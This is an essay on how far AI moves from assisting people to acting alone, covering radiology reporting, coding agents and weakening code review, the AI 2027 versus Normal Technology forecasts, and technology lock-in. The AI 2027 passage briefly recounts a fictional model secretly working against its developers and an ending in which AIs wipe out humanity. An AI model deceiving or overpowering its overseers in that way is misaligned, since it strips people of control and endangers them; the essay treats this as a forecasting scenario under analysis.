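The FDA cleared its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, in 2018, according to The Verge. It checks for eye damage caused by diabetes. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained clearance for ChestLink in 2022. *Sectra Acquires AI Radiology Startup Oxipit to Scale Autonomous Diagnostic Imaging* (Pennic, 2026) explains that ChestLink looks for chest X-rays that are almost certainly normal, writes the final report and removes them from the radiologist's list, leaving the rest for a radiologist.

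In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports screening mammograms on its own. The software may do this only in organised screening, for exams it rates as clearly normal. A second program tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recalls, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. Staff monitor the system as a whole but do not look at the individual mammograms, which puts it between remote supervision and full autonomy. The large study Vara is known for, with more than 460,000 women, tested AI-supported double reading. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the certificate does not cover this mode.

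Uptake of autonomous reporting looks small. A public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, installed Oxipit's ChestLink, which could report 26% of chest X-rays alone, according to a company announcement reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy (*Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*). The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, so that would be nearly 29,000 reports. But when the Swedish imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in March 2026, it expected no material effect on its sales that year. The same month, a medical centre in Cyprus picked Oxipit over two rivals and, according to Oxipit (2026), chose its assistive tools for detection, sorting and pre-filled reports.

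Autonomy also doesn't necessarily save the most work.

| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every mammogram | 2,000 |
| AI sorts mammograms to one or two readers (Sweden, interim result) | about 1,120 |
| AI replaces the second reader | 1,000, plus cases where the two disagree |
| One radiologist reads every chest X-ray | 1,000 |
| AI reports clearly normal chest X-rays alone (Kaunas) | 740 |

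In Sweden, an AI assistant removed 44% of radiologists' readings, while in Kaunas an autonomous product could remove 26%. Anyone forecasting radiologists' workload would therefore be wrong to assume that more autonomy always means fewer readings.

### Why assistance has lasted

American payment rules favour AI that assists radiologists over AI that replaces them. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that let software read alone would lose the fee. Newer billing codes allow an extra fee for AI that checks existing chest CT scans for lung nodules or heart disease risk, and Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools*, argues that they remove the main obstacle to adoption. This applies to AI that assists radiologists, since the software's fee is paid in addition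 to the radiologist's.

Liability also favors keeping radiologists involved. Nobody knows who would be responsible for a cancer that software missed on its own, whereas a radiologist who signs a report is clearly responsible for it. British regulators required a radiologist to check every decision by behold.ai's chest X-ray product, although it had obtained clearance in 2020 to identify normal scans. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), in southern England, introduced a different chest X-ray tool in August and stressed that it only supports decisions.

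Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some specialities, carry out procedures. Herpfer expects them to spend the time AI saves on this other work. Similarly, the labour economist David Autor told the New York Times that predictions of job losses "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do" (quoted in New Savanna, 2025).

Demand for radiology has also grown, with American caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3.2% a year. Whether this protects jobs depends on how much work AI removes. As a hypothetical example, suppose reading takes 60% of a radiologist's time and her other work grows in line with the number of scans. If AI halves reading time, each scan needs 30% less of her time, and the number of scans must rise by 43% to keep all radiologists employed. At 3.2% a year, that takes about 11 years. If AI does all the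 reading, the number of scans must rise by 150%, which takes about 29 years. Rising demand can therefore protect jobs if AI is a good assistant, but it would struggle to do so if software took over reading within a decade.

### A model in which automation wins

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) leaves aside payment rules and liability law, which can change, and examines whether a person alone, a person with AI, or AI alone makes the fewest mistakes.

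Amin and colleagues give an example in which the value of an AI's second opinion depends on whether its errors are independent of the doctor's. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83%. If the AI instead relies on exactly the same evidence as the doctor, so that they always flag the same people, the AI's flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes it for an independent opinion will put the chance at 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and cite experiments in which people make it.

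Their model uses numerical estimates, such as the size of a tumour, instead of yes-or-no flags. Each source of information has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors and grows with the number of clues behind it. The precision is $\tau_0$ for what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ for the doctor's information and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. The average squared error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ for the doctor alone and $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$ for the AI alone. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has.

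A doctor who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always do better with the AI than either would alone, so full automation would never be best. A doctor who ignores it has an average squared error of

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. The factor $1/T$ is the error she would have if the two sources really were independent, and the bracket shows how much the overlap raises it. The table compares the three errors to show which arrangement is best when $\tau_0=\tau_H$, with the AI's precision given as a multiple of the doctor's.

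| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | never | below 3.1 | above 3.1 |
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In every row, AI alone is the best option once it is good enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

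The argument assumes that the AI can keep improving while the overlap stays fixed, which is possible only up to a limit. Suppose the doctor has 100 clues and the AI can reach 50 of them, which make up 20% of all the clues it can reach. The AI can then never have more than 250 clues, or 2.5 times the doctor's precision, which is less than the 3.1 it needs. To pass 3.1, it must be able to reach at least 62 of her 100 clues. With an overlap of 0.85, it must be able to reach 85. This is plausible for a routine chest X-ray, where most of the radiologist's information comes from the image. It is much less plausible when she has examined the patient and talked to the surgeon.

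The model fits the order in which autonomous products appeared. A photograph of the eye, a chest X-ray and a mammogram give the software and the doctor much the same evidence, and when the evidence overlaps that much, the AI needs to be only slightly better than the doctor to do best alone. High overlap should also make AI a poor assistant, but the Swedish radiologists did better with it. Perhaps the software detected things they tended to miss, so the real overlap was low. Sorting may matter too, since it sends the second radiologist to the riskiest mammograms without changing anyone's opinion. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases.

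People's use of AI may change. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, wants trainees to learn when to distrust the software, and warns that nobody can safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to spot errors. Better training would raise the level at which AI alone outperforms a radiologist using AI. That level could also fall. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worries that AI is absorbing the routine work that once taught beginners in many jobs. If software clears the normal scans, new radiologists will see fewer of them, and their own precision may fall.

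Finally, in the model all patients get the same arrangement, whereas ChestLink and Vara handle some patients differently from others. Software can be far better than a doctor at recognising obviously healthy lungs and worse at everything else. Imaging could therefore settle into a lasting split, with software reporting normal screening scans and radiologists with assistants reading the rest.

### Evidence that assistance is only a stage

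A trial could settle the accuracy question by adding a group in which AI reads alone. If AI alone did as well as radiologists with AI, the radiologists would add cost but no accuracy. Hospitals could get similar evidence from their own records by checking how often radiologists overrule the software and which was right. If overruling makes results worse on average, AI has passed the point at which automation is the better choice in the model. The British trial will be less informative about this because it keeps a human first reader.

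For mammograms, the most important decision is whether a national screening programme lets software report alone. Vara says more than 60% of Germany's programme already runs on its software, at over 250,000 screenings a month. It doesn't expect programmes to adopt the autonomous mode right away, but if German guidelines allowed it, many sites could switch without buying a new system. Use of that mode could then jump within a year or two, so a forecaster should not extrapolate from today's low uptake.

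In the United States the equivalent event would be Medicare paying for a final read without a physician. Before that, radiologists could come to sign nearly all AI-drafted reports unchanged. They would still be the software's legal supervisors but would do little more than sign its reports. In November 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to another program that drafts reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Programmers who review AI-written code face a similar risk.

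Radiologist employment will probably change last. In the invented example above, software that halves reading time leaves employment unchanged if the saving arrives over 11 years, and a shortage of radiologists would keep it unchanged for longer. The time a radiologist spends on each scan would fall much earlier.

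## Software development: from suggested code to delegated work

All three end states already coexist in software development. A programmer can accept a line of code that an assistant suggests, hand a whole task to an AI agent and check the result an hour later, or let one program write a change and another approve it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers, such as opening files, editing them and running tests.

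Programmers save their work in batches called commits. When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it before it joins the shared code. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, records every commit and pull request, so researchers can follow this work much more closely than trucking or radiology.

### From finishing lines to taking on tasks

GitHub previewed its Copilot assistant in 2021 and began selling it in June 2022. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next few lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. This was a clear case of human plus assistant. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of their new functions (self-contained blocks of code) with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

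*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the agents that followed into two groups. Synchronous agents, which spread from early 2025, edit many files and run tests while the programmer watches and approves. Asynchronous agents, such as the one GitHub launched in May 2025, take an assigned task, work on a remote machine and return a pull request. Many products now work both ways, so the group depends on how the programmer uses them. A count of people using coding agents therefore combines those working with an assistant and those supervising agents remotely.

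The switch to agents was quick. In March 2025, the AI code editor Cursor had 2.5 times as many code completion users as agent users. About a year later, InfoQ (2026) reported that Cursor had twice as many agent users as completion users, and that autonomous agents wrote 35% of the pull requests its own engineers merged.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured the same change at OpenAI, where several of them work. By June 2026, the company's agent Codex was producing 99.8% of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT together. The share was 63.3% among business customers and 16.5% among people on personal plans. These shares exaggerate how many people use agents, because agents write so much. Only 17.3% of business users and fewer than 1% of personal users had opened Codex in the previous 28 days.

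People are also delegating bigger tasks. The share of personal Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A model estimated these durations, and OpenAI calls the estimates directional (Virtualization Review, 2026).

### How closely people watch

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which timed how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. At the start of 2026, most people were still giving the agent short jobs.

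New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have stopped checking every step in advance and instead watch for trouble. They may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

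Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study excludes scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says these runs are a substantial share of activity, and they are the closest to full autonomy, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all use.

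A Stanford group that Anthropic allowed to study Claude conversations from April and May 2026 found a similar division in other kinds of work. In nearly three quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted.

Developers can use AI heavily while delegating little to it. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. The survey predates most of the growth in asynchronous agents, and respondents may have understood "fully delegate" in different ways.

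The heaviest users have already moved to remote supervision. In the top tenth of Cursor's users, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. Even so, cloud-agent conversations with more human input ended in merged code more often. About a third of the conversations with a single instruction produced a pull request, and people merged 67% of those pull requests, so about 22% of these conversations ended in merged code. Over four fifths of the conversations with 12 or more exchanges produced a pull request, and people merged 59% of those, so at least 47% ended in merged code. Some of the gap may arise because people give up early on tasks that are going badly.

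### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

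To estimate how much of this came from AI, they compared each developer's output after she started using it with her own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose about 12% as soon as a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with use to about 46% by April 2026. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether better models or something else caused it. The gain was small and not statistically significant in code older than 2022. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

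They checked whether developers were gaming the target by splitting their work into small pull requests, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers could not keep up as the company's pull requests tripled and the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, with the total in early 2025 set at 100.

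| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without a comment doubled. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. If output tripled again and the number of reviews with comments stayed the same, reviewers would comment on about 7% of changes.

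So far this has caused little visible damage at the company. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. A change that no colleague reviewed is not necessarily fully autonomous, since its author may have watched the agent write it.

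Human review has declined less uniformly in open-source projects run by AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a human review throughout the period. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

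### Much more code, few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured how much the developers' output rose at each stage of work after they adopted code completion, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
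| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because so many programmers now use AI privately that a comparison with today's non-adopters would be misleading. Anything else that changed during that year could look like an effect of AI, but they found no such effect when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. The data exclude most software that companies write for internal use. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

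Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the previous one grows by 1%, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

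Even if people eventually only supervised, the time they spend on review would therefore still limit output. Companies could get past this limit if AI made each review quicker or if people reviewed less. The company with the doubling target reduced human review for part of its work.

Better software lets one person supervise more robotaxis because the cars need help only when they are stuck, but a coding agent's work needs checking even when nothing went wrong. If an agent takes an hour to write a change and a person takes 20 minutes to review it, that person can keep up with three agents. If a new model writes the change in half an hour, the same person can keep up with only one and a half. Better models will raise the number of agents per person only if they also make reviews shorter or lead people to skip some of them.

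Software companies also have a stronger financial incentive than robotaxi companies to replace remote supervision with full autonomy. A robotaxi company at Waymo's level would save a few cents a mile by removing its remaining remote staff, while a software company whose reviewers are the bottleneck could release more software by removing them.

### Whether supervisors can keep up

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervisors need. People can't reliably spot an agent's errors in the finished product, so a developer has to follow the work as it happens. But the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and it asks for permission so often that she stops paying attention to what she approves. She also writes less code herself, so she gets less practice in the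 skill she needs to notice mistakes.

The more a machine can do alone, the less prepared its operator is when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could influence later models, since companies train them partly on human feedback. They recommend deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotation of supervisors and regular practice without AI, all of which take up some of the time that agents save.

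Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports. The rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues found fits the argument. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often counts against it, although it doesn't show whether those users catch the errors that matter. A company could test the argument directly by planting known errors in agents' work and checking whether programmers who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer than newcomers do.

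*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats supervision as something to switch on and off. It starts from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test might edit the wrong file, and the confusing result might then cause it to misdiagnose the next problem. In recorded coding sessions and in a separate benchmark, models that accounted for recent errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The coding evidence is thin because the sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors.

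In a simple version of their model, with one kind of error, the expected number of errors per hour at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_k \alpha\,2^{-(t-t_k)/h}$$

The baseline error rate is $\mu$. Each past error, at time $t_k$, adds $\alpha$ to the rate, and this increase halves every $h$ hours. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors an hour, each error adds 0.6, and the increase halves every 30 minutes. If it is worth a person's time to step in whenever the rate is above 0.25, she should take over after an error and hand the work back an hour later. If a second error occurs half an hour after the first, she should stay for about another 77 minutes.

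In the full model, careful checking can also stop one error from leading to another, and every handover carries a penalty. In simulations, the policy that Yan and colleagues trained scored better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. They assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt.

If Yan and colleagues are right about clusters, someone overseeing six agents could spend an hour or more on one while the other five run unwatched. Companies would then need spare supervisors, as robotaxi control rooms do.

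### Two forecasts from April 2025

Two publications from April 2025 disagree about where this leads. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. By late 2026 in the story, AI can do the work of junior programmers, and people who can manage and check teams of agents are in great demand. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Thousands of copies speed up AI research, and by September the company has an AI that is a better researcher than any human.

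That same month the company's staff find signs that this model is working against them, and in October a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and in 2030 the AIs wipe out humanity. In the other, it slows down and replaces the model with one whose reasoning people can follow, and a small group ends up in control of superintelligent AI.

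In *AI 2027*, people stop writing code before the story splits into two endings, which differ over whether people still control the AI. The scenario therefore offers only one path for a forecast of programmers' jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology changes quickly. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much manual labour and people moved to running the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift, in which more human work becomes controlling AI by specifying tasks, monitoring systems and checking results. They also think companies have a commercial reason to keep people in charge, because AI without oversight makes too many expensive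 mistakes. The long-term arrangement they expect is therefore close to remote supervision.

The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates several times but not its end state. Its members said that 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and some of his colleagues' medians were later. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That spring, as coding agents improved, they moved their dates earlier again, reversing part of the delay.

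Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates and so had little to revise. In September 2025 they explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. That November, members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that the world would no longer be normal if such systems arrived and spread soon. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore a forecast conditional on strong AGI not arriving soon.

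### How the two forecasts stand in December 2026

Both publications predict much the same for late 2026, with programmers spending their time directing and checking agents. In *AI 2027* this stage lasts a few months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last indefinitely. Most of the evidence from 2026, such as the use of parallel agents and people planning while the agent executes, is therefore consistent with both forecasts.

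The speed of adoption supports *AI 2027*. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that software is an unusually easy case, because programmers can undo most mistakes, and that few people outside the field use agents.

The decline in human review is harder for them to explain. They expected companies to keep control because losing it would be harmful, yet this company let through nearly a third of its changes without a colleague's review, and its coarse measures of quality held steady. If hidden problems appear in a year or two, their argument will look much stronger.

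Demirer and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with *AI 2027*, in which faster coding soon leads to faster research. Ordinary developers produced much more code but only slightly more finished software. AI companies may do better, since they can reorganise their work around agents and have a strong incentive to. The scenario's decisive events are set between March and October 2027, so it is too early to say that they failed to happen.

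Some observations in the next year or two would fit one forecast much better than the other.

| Observation | If people keep supervising | If supervision is only a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Releases compared with code written | Releases keep lagging behind | Releases catch up without more reviewers |
| Reaction to a costly failure in unreviewed code | Companies bring back human review | Companies add another AI reviewer |
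| Planning decisions, including in unattended runs | People make most of them | Agents make most of them |
| Pace of AI research at the leading companies | Limited by people and experiments | Rises sharply with the same staff |

A controlled experiment would be faster. A company could randomly assign AI-written changes to a human reviewer or to AI review alone, then count defects and outages six months later. If the two groups did equally well, human review would be delaying changes without improving their quality, much as in the imaging model where automation overtakes assistance. Forecasts of how many working hours AI will assist do not help here, since both publications expect the number to be high.

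### What a branching story adds, and how it misleads

In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model, which shortens OpenBrain's lead and makes the committee more reluctant to slow down. The story gives a reader several conditional forecasts and the order in which to look for the events. A list of probabilities might give a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by some date and a 40% chance that China steals an American model, but it would not show how one affects the other.

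Both endings share the same history up to October 2027, so a reader can trace their differences to the committee's vote. An official who wants to know what she could do about AI learns more from this than from a single probability of disaster. Writing month by month also forces authors to make their assumptions fit together, because the computers, staff and money in one chapter have to come from an earlier one.

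Detail makes a story seem more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

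A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. This does not refute *AI 2027*, because many other stories could lead to the same end state. But how convincing the steps are is the wrong basis for judging the end state.

The date in a story causes similar confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and 42% later or never. A story set in her most likely year would take place in 2027, even though her median is 2030 and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027, partly because of its title.

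The *AI 2027* team wrote the disastrous ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the other as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, so the two endings do not have equal standing as forecasts. Both also leave out a world in which programmers are still checking agents' work in 2035, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the normal case.

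Their essay has the opposite weakness of being hard to test, because it has no month-by-month story. A reader can check *AI 2027* against the news each month, but it is hard to say how fast AI would have to spread through software companies to show that "decades" was wrong.

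## Video recorders, keyboards and reactors: whether the winner could be foreseen

Nobody can yet say whether people will still check coding agents' work in 2035. Past contests between technologies are easier to study, because we know which technology won and can ask how early a careful forecaster could have predicted it. Economists have argued most about video recorders, typewriter keyboards and nuclear reactors, where the best product may not have won.

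Much of the argument goes back to a small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. He first circulated it in 1983 through IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and published the final version in 1989 after 14 rewrites, according to the institute.

### Arthur's model

Some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience and improve the design, or because adopters benefit directly from each other. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Path Dependence*, a survey of this literature, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of its neighbours use that gauge.

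Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose at once and keeps the choice for good. Half the buyers, called R, prefer A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. Nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its price to win buyers.

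| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology, and $r$ and $s$ are the values that each earlier purchase adds. R buyers initially prefer A, so $a_R > b_R$, and S buyers prefer B, so $b_S > a_S$.

An R buyer gives up her favourite once B is far enough ahead, and an S buyer does the same once A is. Comparing the two columns gives the switching conditions:

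$$n_B-n_A>\frac{a_R-b_R}{r}\quad\text{(R buys B)},\qquad n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}\quad\text{(S buys A)}$$

Only the difference between the two technologies' numbers of adopters matters. While it is small, it rises by one when an R buyer arrives and falls by one when an S buyer arrives. To an observer who knows every value in the table but not the order of arrival, it is a random walk, like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Once the difference passes a threshold, both kinds of buyer choose the leading technology, so every purchase widens the gap and the walk never returns. The thresholds are therefore called absorbing barriers, and passing one is called lock-in, because the leader then has so many adopters that its rival can no longer displace it.

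Suppose, with invented numbers, that an R buyer values A at 10 and B at 7.5, an S buyer values A at 5.5 and B at 10, and each purchase of a technology raises its value by 1 for later buyers. R buyers switch to B once it is 3 purchases ahead, and S buyers switch to A once it is 5 ahead. If the first five buyers are S, R, S, S and S, B leads by four purchases to one. The next R buyer gets 11 from A and 11.5 from B, so that buyer chooses B, as does everyone afterwards. The order of arrival can decide which technology wins. With five R buyers and three S buyers, A wins if the five R buyers come first, and B wins if the three S buyers do.

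One of the technologies is certain to win eventually. From any undecided position, seven R buyers in a row are enough to lock in A. Each group of seven buyers has a 1 in 128 chance of being all R, so the chance that the market is still undecided shrinks towards zero as more groups arrive. In this example, lock-in takes 15 purchases on average.

The winner is not certain. Each step is equally likely to go up or down, so the expected difference stays at zero until the end. If A wins with probability $p$, the walk stops at +5 with probability $p$ and at −3 otherwise. Setting $5p-3(1-p)=0$ gives $p=3/8$, or 37.5%. For thresholds that need no rounding, the general formula is

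$$p=\frac{s(a_R-b_R)}{s(a_R-b_R)+r(b_S-a_S)}$$

B is the better technology for buyers as a group. Before counting the benefit of earlier purchases, it is worth 8.75 to the average buyer and A is worth 7.75. A still wins three times in eight. A subsidy of 1 to everyone who buys A, starting with the first buyer, would raise A's chance of winning to 50%. Once B was 100 purchases ahead, even R buyers would need a subsidy of more than 97.5 each to return to A.

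Winners are hard to foresee when people's preferences are evenly split and the benefit of following others is large compared with those preferences. The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers of buyers. With 60% R buyers instead of 50%, A's chance in the example rises from 37.5% to 73%. If each earlier purchase also added only 0.1 instead of 1, lock-in would come much later, the R majority would have time to affect the outcome, and A's chance would exceed 99.9%.

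Some markets have no winner. Arthur's example of falling returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. When returns fall, buyers move towards whichever technology is behind, and both survive. Two technologies with increasing returns can also share a market if the improvements run out before either gets far enough ahead.

### VHS against Betamax

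Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in Japan in spring 1975. JVC, a smaller company whose parent was the electronics giant Matsushita, followed with VHS in October 1976. The two used similar technology but different cassettes. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives yearly production figures, from which we can calculate the difference between the two formats that Arthur's model tracks.

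| Year | Beta recorders made (thousands) | VHS recorders made (thousands) | VHS share of the year's production | Beta's lead in all recorders made so far (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% | 85 |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% | 170 |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% | −114 |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% | −2,033 |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% | −37,686 |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% | −187,434 |

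Two things in the table don't fit the simple model. Beta's lead of 170,000 at the end of 1977 was far too big to come from the random order of buyers. Companies had made about 1.07 million recorders by then, and that many tosses of a fair coin would rarely give a difference between heads and tails of more than about 2,000. Beta also lost its lead within a year, so any point of no return on Beta's side lay beyond 170,000. Cusumano and colleagues record that Beta's production kept growing until 1984, whereas in the model a losing technology sells nothing after lock-in. Arthur's variation in which every buyer has slightly different preferences fits better, because buyers then switch a few at a time.

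Sangin Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the American video recorder market might have developed differently. He found no critical mass beyond which the outcome was irreversible, and Sony's countermoves interrupted the trend toward VHS only temporarily.

The choices of a few companies mattered most. Sony showed its Betamax recorder to JVC, Matsushita and the American company RCA in 1974, but it had already begun preparing to manufacture it, so partners could influence little. RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers and concluded that customers needed at least two hours of recording time, while Betamax offered one. In July 1975 Hitachi asked for a licence, and Sony refused because it wanted to improve the machine first and hoped to win over Matsushita. Sony was also unwilling to build recorders for other companies to sell under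 their own names.

JVC supplied finished machines to anyone who would support VHS and let partners help develop the format. Hitachi joined in December 1975 and helped recruit Sharp and Mitsubishi. In February 1977 RCA asked for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and had a four-hour version within two months, although JVC's staff objected to the loss of picture quality. By 1978 the VHS companies could make 126,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for the Beta companies.

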